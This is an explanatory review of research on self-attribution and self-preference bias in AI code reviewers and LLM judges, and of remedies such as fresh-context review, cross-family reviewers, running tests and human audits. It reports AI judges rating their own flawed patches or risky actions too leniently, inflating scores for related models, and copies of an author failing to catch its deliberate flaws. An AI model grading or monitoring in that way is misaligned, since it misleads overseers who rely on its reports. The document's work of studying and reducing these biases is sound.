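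Khullar and colleagues also had models review patches they had written that contained a security flaw. The models rated the risk and said whether to approve the pull request. In one setting, self-attribution bias made them five times as likely to approve as a fresh reviewer. Approvals rose most in the next-turn setting, which most resembles a developer's follow-up question. But the bias is strongest in the same-turn setting according to the paper's conclusion and its AUROC figures, so which setting is worse seems to depend on the measure.

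Telling a model who wrote a flawed patch affected its risk scores much less than having it write the patch earlier in the same conversation. In a fresh conversation, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average scores under these three conditions typically stayed within about 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They fell well below that range when the model had just written the patch in the same conversation.

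Khullar and colleagues' half-point label effect is similar in size to the one Chae and colleagues found, which was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale and would be about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The two studies therefore disagree less about labels than their conclusions suggest. The main difference is that Khullar and colleagues also measured implied authorship, which had a larger effect than the label.

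The bias also appeared when models used other tools. In a simulation with confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking it. Large shifts in the opposite direction were only a fifth to a tenth as common. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

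Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, but those judges received the answers in a fresh prompt.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) offers some further evidence that the setting matters. A model did better when it reviewed work in a fresh session than when it reviewed the work twice in the session that had produced it. In the original session, a second review brought no clear benefit over a single one. However, the fresh and repeated reviews also used different languages, which may account for some of the difference.

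### Why tests on other authors' code miss the effect

Companies usually test an AI reviewer off-policy, on a fixed set of code from other models or people. In on-policy testing, the model judges work it has just produced, as it would in use.

A team that wants its coding agent to check its own patches through a follow-up question could test this by inserting each of another model's stored patches as the agent's previous message and asking for a rating. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the agent would do well on this test but might do worse on patches it actually wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared as Claude's own earlier messages, while GPT-5 scored 0.92 when rating its own patches in the same position.

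The team would conclude that the follow-up question works as well as a fresh review and choose a pass mark on that basis. A pass mark of 7 might stop nearly all the wrong patches in the test. But once the agent was rating its own patches, some wrong ones that would have scored 5 might score 8 and pass.

Comparing Claude with GPT-5 changes both the judge and its relationship to the author, so the comparison can't settle the matter alone. Khullar and colleagues also tested many other pairs of judge and author, and the bias was concentrated where both were the same model. A peculiarity of Claude or GPT-5 is therefore an unlikely explanation. The next-turn results are safer to rely on here, because Khullar and colleagues also report same-turn figures for other models' code but explain elsewhere that reasoning models don't allow that test.

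There were exceptions outside code, where implied authorship made models more lenient in one test and mostly harsher in another. In 200 computer-use scenarios, models underestimated the risk of actions they hadn't chosen when the conversation presented those actions as theirs. In a test on essays about ethical questions, which the models hadn't written either, seven of the ten rated the essays as more harmful on average when the conversation implied that they had written them. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essays' favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against them for Gemma 3 27B.

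The same problem limits most earlier experiments on self-preference. Chen and colleagues, for example, showed judges their own code, but in a new prompt alongside competing code. That design can detect a preference for a certain style or a tendency to repeat a mistake, but not leniency that arises only when the code appears in the judge's own earlier message.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's work

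Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related failure in maths and logic. The experiment puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then lets the model continue. In one of the simplest cases, the error is that 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui measures

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

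where success means reaching the right answer despite the error. If a model succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own, the blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the average was 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These models were able to correct many of the errors, because they did so when the errors came from the user. But nobody asked them to check anything. A reply to a user who says that 1 + 1 = 3 will address the mistake, whereas a reply that already contains an answer can end there. Some of the blind spot is probably a tendency to stop after answering rather than a favourable view of their own work. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which fits this reading.

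Tsui also inserted most of the errors, so the main test mostly used mistakes the models hadn't made themselves. In a separate test on errors that models had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when Tsui presented the errors as the user's. Tsui treats this as a minimum for how many errors the models could have caught in their own replies. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case changing the apparent author wouldn't help. For these models, shared mistakes may well have mattered more than implied authorship, whereas GPT-5 recognised nearly all of its wrong patches in a fresh conversation.

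Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of example answers, the median answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 and 170 of them. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models already trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

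That last result seems to conflict with the finding that extra reasoning didn't reduce self-attribution bias, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models could correct an answer while they were still working on it, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of a finished patch. A model may be good at revising unfinished work and still rate its finished work too generously.

### Possible explanations

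Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to commitment in people, who often defend a decision because they made it. A language model may have learned the same pattern from human writing. But commitment alone doesn't explain why models are more lenient towards patches they actually wrote. In the next-turn setting, the model's only record of writing the patch is the text of the conversation. If an experimenter replaces the patch with another model's, the rest of the conversation stays the same, so the model must be responding to something in the code itself.

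This points to some form of recognition, which is how Khullar and colleagues interpret it. *Style, Not Self* found that models could barely identify their own short functions, which is hard to reconcile with recognition unless familiar code can influence a model that can't tell who wrote it. Familiarity can't fully explain the bias, though, because GPT-5 rated the same patch more strictly in a fresh conversation, where the code was just as familiar. The bias seems to require both familiar code and a conversation that presents the code as the model's own.

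Another possible explanation, suggested by Khullar and colleagues, is that companies train models to behave like coherent agents, and this coherence distorts their ratings. A model that hands over a patch and immediately calls it wrong contradicts itself. Based on Tsui's data, many training examples seem to contain few such reversals.

Tsui also found evidence of a mechanism inside two small models. Tsui recorded the models' internal activity when an error was in their own reply and when it was in the user's message, then calculated the average difference. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error in its own reply made it correct more errors. Tsui attributes the effect to the speaker's role in the conversation rather than to authorship, since the experiment can't separate the two. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism affects how larger models rate code.

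None of these explanations requires a model to protect its own work deliberately. Khullar and colleagues say the effect can resemble collusion between an AI author and an AI reviewer, even in models that are very unlikely to be scheming.

They also acknowledge that their prompts and tasks were simple. They didn't test long sessions with many turns, or ones where software condenses the earlier conversation to save space. A long session could make the bias worse by giving the model more earlier decisions to defend, or reduce it if failed tests and a developer's corrections lead the model to rate the patch lower. They had few natural examples of models taking seriously harmful actions, and only the correctness test had an objective measure of which ratings were right. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown how large the bias is in the strongest reviewers of late 2026.

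## What biased review would cost oversight, and what reduces the bias

A biased verdict does harm only if something depends on it. A repository may merge a change because an AI reviewer approved it. A developer may publish an AI judge's scores as evidence that a model is safe, or reward a model in training for answers the judge rates highly. The damage depends on the size of the bias and on how many mistakes the judge would make without it.

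### How much gets past a current reviewer

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed a stronger set of tests called SWE-ABS. The reviewers could read the problem report and the whole code base, run commands, and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table gives the results from the paper's first version, which the team has since revised and retitled.

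| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% at every setting |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% |

The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. More effort lowered this rate for all three models, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

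The labels are open to doubt because the stronger tests come from the official fix and may demand more than the problem report asked for. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after the reviews were in and changed 11. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the report required what the failing test checks. It answered yes for 6 of the wrong patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14 (the other three had no failing test). Leaving out those 32 patches lowers Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort from 45% to 35%, or 8 of 23, and the benefit of effort is no longer statistically clear. The 45% may therefore overstate how often the best setting passes code that a maintainer would call wrong. But Opus was also one of the reviewers under test, and no person checked its answers. Shen also develops a coding tool that uses this kind of review gate.

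In 111 of 290 approvals of wrong patches, the reviewer named the defect in its feedback but approved the patch anyway. A person who read the feedback could have stopped those patches, but a merge rule based only on the verdict would let them in. At high effort, Opus named the defect in 14 of its 25 wrong approvals. If a person had caught all 14, its false acceptance rate would have fallen from 45% to 20%. It's unclear how much extra reading this would take, because Shen and colleagues didn't count how often reviewers raised similar concerns about correct patches they approved.

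Remembering the official fix didn't help Opus reject wrong patches either. Given only the problem report, it could reproduce about two-thirds of the new lines in the official fixes, presumably from training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it remembered completely, and 31% for problems whose fix it remembered partly. It may have compared the patches with the remembered fix instead of checking what the code did, or the problems whose fixes it remembered completely may have been harder.

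The experiment didn't compare authors, so it shows the scale of ordinary error and not of bias.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches, but some reviewers reject correct code far more often. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, five models checked short Python programs against a task description without running them. When GPT-4o was asked only for a yes or no, it rejected 36% of the correct MBPP solutions and accepted 4% of the buggy ones. When the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict, it rejected 74% of the correct solutions, and when the prompt asked for a corrected version as well, it rejected 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 56% and 62% of them under all three prompts.

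In about half of the false rejections, the reviewer claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, the reviewer cited a requirement that wasn't in the description. Shen's reviewers probably did better on correct code because they were newer models, could run the code, and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

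False rejections waste the author's time. They can also damage the code if an agent acts on them automatically, as happened when Xiang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 rewrite Claude's solutions. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) recommends letting the agent that makes the fixes leave the hard ones to people.

Bias could also put more of this burden on human authors. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected correct human-written functions far more often than correct AI-written ones. If current reviewers did the same, people would have to defend good code that could have been merged without argument if an AI had written it.

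### What a bias would add

The stronger tests reject 16.7% of the agents' Django patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 agent patches that pass a project's own tests would be wrong. A reviewer with Opus's error rates at high effort would accept 45% of the wrong patches, or about 75, and reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones.

If the reviewer ran on the same model as the author, and this raised its false acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, about 109 wrong patches would get through. The 20 points are an assumption, and no experiment has measured such a figure for a current reviewer.

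| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Number that get through | Share of merged patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100% | 167 | 17% |
| No bias | 45% | 75 | 9% |
| Assumed bias of 10 points | 55% | 92 | 10% |
| Assumed bias of 20 points | 65% | 109 | 12% |

After the control for poor judging, the largest self-preference that remained on MBPP+ was about ten points, so 20 points is probably a pessimistic assumption. The ten-point figure is only a rough guide because it comes from choices between two solutions.

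Even then, ordinary error lets through more wrong patches than the bias adds. Running Opus at low effort instead of high would do slightly more harm than the assumed bias, letting 112 wrong patches through. A team would notice the effect of low effort if it tested the reviewer on anyone's code, but it would notice a bias towards code from the reviewer's own model only if the test included such code.

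The numbers also hold only if nobody else reads the changes. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites industry data in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani notes that the data come from companies that sell tools in this market. If the data are roughly right, an AI reviewer's approval is increasingly the only check a change receives.

### Safety scores that come from an AI judge

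Companies also use AI judges to measure how safe their models are. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates test scenarios for a given behaviour, runs them on a model and scores the results. In its first published comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 16 leading models, including other Claude models, on four behaviours, two of which were sabotage during long tasks and self-preferential bias. The main result for each behaviour is the share of 100 test runs that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. Anthropic says the four sets of tests took only a few days to design and generate.

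A small bias could change that figure a lot. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 runs deserve a score of 7 or more, and eight of those deserve exactly 7. If the judge takes one point off because the behaviour looks familiar, those eight runs fall below 7 and the reported rate drops from 20% to 12%, so the model appears safer although its behaviour hasn't changed. This example is invented, and Bloom's published comparison is no evidence that Claude did this.

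The software company Tessl reports capability scores in which Claude Opus 4.7 gave its own work 96.5 points, while two other judges gave it an average of 91.9. Tessl concludes that Claude models grade Claude's output four to five points too high. But Opus was also the most generous judge of GPT-5.5's work. Opus scored its own work 4.2 points above GPT-5.5's, whereas GPT-5.5 put Opus ahead by 0.8, so the part of the gap that could be self-preference is closer to three points. Claude Sonnet gave Opus a lead of about seven points, more than Opus gave itself. All three judges ranked Opus first, but the range from 0.8 to about seven points would matter to a buyer who cared about the size of the lead.

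### Training a model to please its judge

If developers train a model on a judge's preferences, the model may learn to resemble the judge without getting better at the task, and the same judge will then give it higher scores.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, tested a version of this problem. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The teachers then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers to two standard sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Each judge saw only answers by students, one of which had been trained on that judge's own answers.

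For two students with different teachers, Li and colleagues measure how far each teacher favours its own student:

excess = (win rate from the student's own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% exceeds that by 10 points, so its excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If Gemini's student has the same excess, the score is 20%. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce the score.

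With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, 16.4% for Llama with Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o with Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. If both teachers are equally biased, a score of 23.6% means each teacher prefers its own student about 62% of the time, while the other teacher prefers that student 38% of the time. Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but every high score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had preferences too similar for either to favour its own student over the other's.

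Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the teacher and the judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The judge is a close relative of the teacher (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| The judge is an older relative (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

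Switching to another model from the same company therefore removed much of the effect. Even a model from another company may have the same preferences if it was trained on output from the first company's models, and companies rarely disclose their training data.

The judges could barely identify their own students' answers. When shown two answers, GPT-4o picked its student's 52% of the time and Llama did so 30% of the time. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. In a separate test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges seem to have responded to style without identifying whose it was, as with short Python functions.

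The 23.6% comes from students that copied their teacher's answers. In a separate test, the teacher only chose between two of the student's answers, and training reinforced its choices. That setup is closer to rewarding a model for a reviewer's approval, and it produced a score of only 5.2%. A single round may understate the risk, though, because *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* reports that a biased judge can pass on unintended traits through its choices alone, and that these traits grow stronger over repeated rounds. Judges can inherit preferences too. Liu, Li and colleagues found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges trained on a stronger model's evaluations learn to favour that model's answers.

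Programming questions were among the more affected types in the leakage study, and maths questions were the least affected. A coding agent rewarded for an AI reviewer's approval might learn to write the reassuring comments that made Moon and colleagues' judges accept more wrong code. The same reviewer would then be a weaker check before the agent's code was merged. Nobody has demonstrated this with a current coding agent, and rewarding the agent for passing tests would limit it.

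### Whether this undermines AI review

Some researchers see the bias as a threat to scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI whose work they can't fully check. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long texts and then judge the answers. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3, picked its own answer as better in 73% of comparisons, when it was better in 66%. The stronger models were better judges overall but did much worse when their own answer was wrong. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the models people would most want as supervisors may be the least able to detect their own faults, and that a model monitoring a copy of itself for cheating may miss it. But their experiment lacked Roytburg and colleagues' control for poor judging, so part of the effect is probably ordinary error.

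Others treat the bias as one more source of error to plan around. Even with the assumed 20-point bias, the reviewer in the worked example cuts the share of wrong patches from 17% to 12% for about 12 cents a review. Shen and colleagues think such a gate should supplement tests, not replace them. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own reviewer, though on weak evidence.

For accidental bugs, the second view is stronger. A reviewer that catches some of them is useful as long as the team knows the reviewer's error rate on the code it actually reviews and doesn't drop other checks because the reviewer approved the code.

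That argument fails if the author is trying to get bad code approved. An error rate measured on accidental bugs doesn't predict how often the reviewer will miss deliberate flaws, because the author can look for whatever the reviewer misses, and an author that is a copy of the reviewer is well placed to find it. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Trad and colleagues in which an AI judge detected deliberately deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. A team can't rely on a second instance of the author's model to catch deliberate flaws, however well it performs on ordinary bugs.

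### What the remedies achieve

No experiment has compared all the remedies on the same task. The table lists the best available results but doesn't rank them, because their units differ.

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Chance that GPT-5 rates its own wrong patch above a correct one | 8% to 11% | 1% |
| Second reviewer from another family | Planted errors that two reviews found | 43% | 57% |
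| Separate criteria | Self-preference of four judges, mostly on prose | – | 31.5% lower on average |
| Disguised authorship | How often Llama 3.3 70B chose a correct solution over its own wrong one | 32% | 48% |
| More effort | Wrong patches that Opus 5.5 accepted | 67% | 45% |
| Running tests | Correct MBPP solutions that five models rejected | 69% | 29% |
| Calibration against people's choices | GPT-4's lean towards models trained on its answers | 17.8 points | 7.3 points |

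Reviewing code in a fresh conversation is the easiest measure to recommend, because it takes little effort and removes the setting that causes self-attribution bias. It does not address mistakes that the model would make again.

A reviewer from another family can help with those, but much of the measured gain may come from the second model being better. The delivery company DoorDash tested combinations of models on 105 past cases from its own code. Its production reviewer, which pairs two Claude models, a "scout" and a reviewer, found 53.6% of the known problems, weighted by importance, while GPT-5.5 without a scout found 30.7%. A scout from Moonshot's Kimi family with a Claude reviewer did better still. These comparisons change both the models and how they work together, so they don't isolate the benefit of mixing families.

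Separate criteria have the weakest support for code, because Yang and colleagues tested them mostly on other tasks.

### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng tried to stop judges from recognising their own answers by replacing two words in each with synonyms. The judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. In cases where its own answer was wrong, Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 27% to 34%, and Kimi K2's rose from 29% to 32%. People who compared the original and altered answers saw no difference in quality. The judges also reacted more strongly to the changed words in their own answers than in other models' answers, which suggests the synonyms didn't work merely by making the answers worse. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell by at most 2.8 points for the others.

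For a more thorough disguise, the researchers had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge then favoured its own wrong answers more than before. With no difference in style to go on, it probably chose the answer it agreed with.

Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder restructure code solutions to MBPP+ tasks without changing their output, for example by turning one style of loop into another. They looked only at tasks where the judge's own solution was wrong and a rival's was right. After the restructuring, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge rose from 25% to 30%, averaged over six rivals, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 32% to 48%. But the samples were small, and the percentages for one rival are consistent with as few as six tasks.

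The results for code also don't fit the explanation well. Llama 3.3 70B could hardly recognise its own code even before it was restructured, and on average its recognition score fell by only three or four points while its accuracy rose by about 16 points. Restructuring may have made the code look less familiar, or it may have made the faults easier to see. Mahbub and Feng didn't report what restructuring does when the judge's own code is right, so the judge may also have judged good code more harshly.

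In *Style, Not Self*, normalising the code removed Claude's preference for its own solutions, but deleting comments also removes information a reviewer can use. A team could keep the original for the main review and run a second review on a normalised copy. If the verdicts differ, the code's surface features are influencing the reviewer, and a person should look at the change.

### Why reasoning helps with some biases

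More reasoning helps most when the judge hasn't yet worked out whether the code is right. A reviewer that traces what happens when the bank's reply is lost may find the double charge it missed on a quick reading. That would explain why effort helped in Shen's experiment, and why judges that reasoned first were less likely to favor their own wrong MBPP+ solutions.

Self-attribution bias is a different problem, because GPT-5 could already recognise its wrong patches in a fresh conversation. Any further reasoning takes place in the conversation that caused the bias, and the model may use it to justify the patch it has just delivered. This is an inference, but it fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that the amount of reasoning made no consistent difference.

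Reasoning should also do little to reduce a judge's preference for a certain style, because the judge can always produce reasons for its choice. In the leakage study, step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4's lean towards related models only from 17.8 to 15.6 points. Instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not reduce it (18.3 points), while adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

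The prompts that led to GPT-4o's false rejections asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict, and the rejections aren't evidence that reasoning can make a reviewer worse. The request for an explanation probably signalled that there was something to find. Teams that want a reviewer to reason should ask for the reasoning before the verdict.

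### Running tests

A test result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how familiar it looks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses tests to filter out false rejections. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, software runs both versions on a set of tests. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. On MBPP, the average false rejection rate of the five models fell from 69% to 29%, and the share of buggy programs they accepted hardly rose.

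That result overstates how well the filter would work on a real project. The filter ran the benchmark's own tests, which correct solutions pass almost by definition. Real projects seldom have tests that can establish whether a patch is correct, and those that do have less need of a reviewer. SWE-ABS rejected 18.6% of all the agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

Giving reviewers tools isn't enough either. Shen's reviewers could run anything they liked, yet Opus at low effort ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews. A team can require reviewers to support their verdicts with evidence. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a command with its result or a specific input with its output, which someone else can check in seconds. Approvals are harder to support because no single test proves that a patch has no bugs.

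### Human audits of a sample

An audit can show whether the reviewer is biased, though it doesn't reduce the bias. It can also supply the human judgements needed to correct for the bias, as expert ratings did for Spiliopoulou and colleagues.

People can check for bias by rechecking a random sample of approved changes, but the sample has to be very large. In the worked example, 9% of approved patches are wrong without bias and 12% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, people would have to recheck about 1,300 approved patches from each of two groups of authors. Testing the reviewer on patches already known to be wrong requires far fewer patches. About 100 from each group would be enough to distinguish a false acceptance rate of 45% from one of 65%. The random sample is still useful for finding kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

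The auditors need to look for faults themselves as well as checking what AI reviewers reported. *LLM Code Reviews*, a small study of one software team, scored eight models against 154 problems that people had confirmed. A list like this is useful for comparing reviewers, but if it comes only from what the models flagged, it leaves out any bug they all missed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a good model for an audit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid maintainers of three open-source projects to review agents' patches for 95 problems. Reviewers received a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, which gave them a reason to read carefully. They also reviewed the original human solutions to the same problems. Without that comparison, a high rejection rate for AI patches might just mean that the maintainers were strict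 with everyone.
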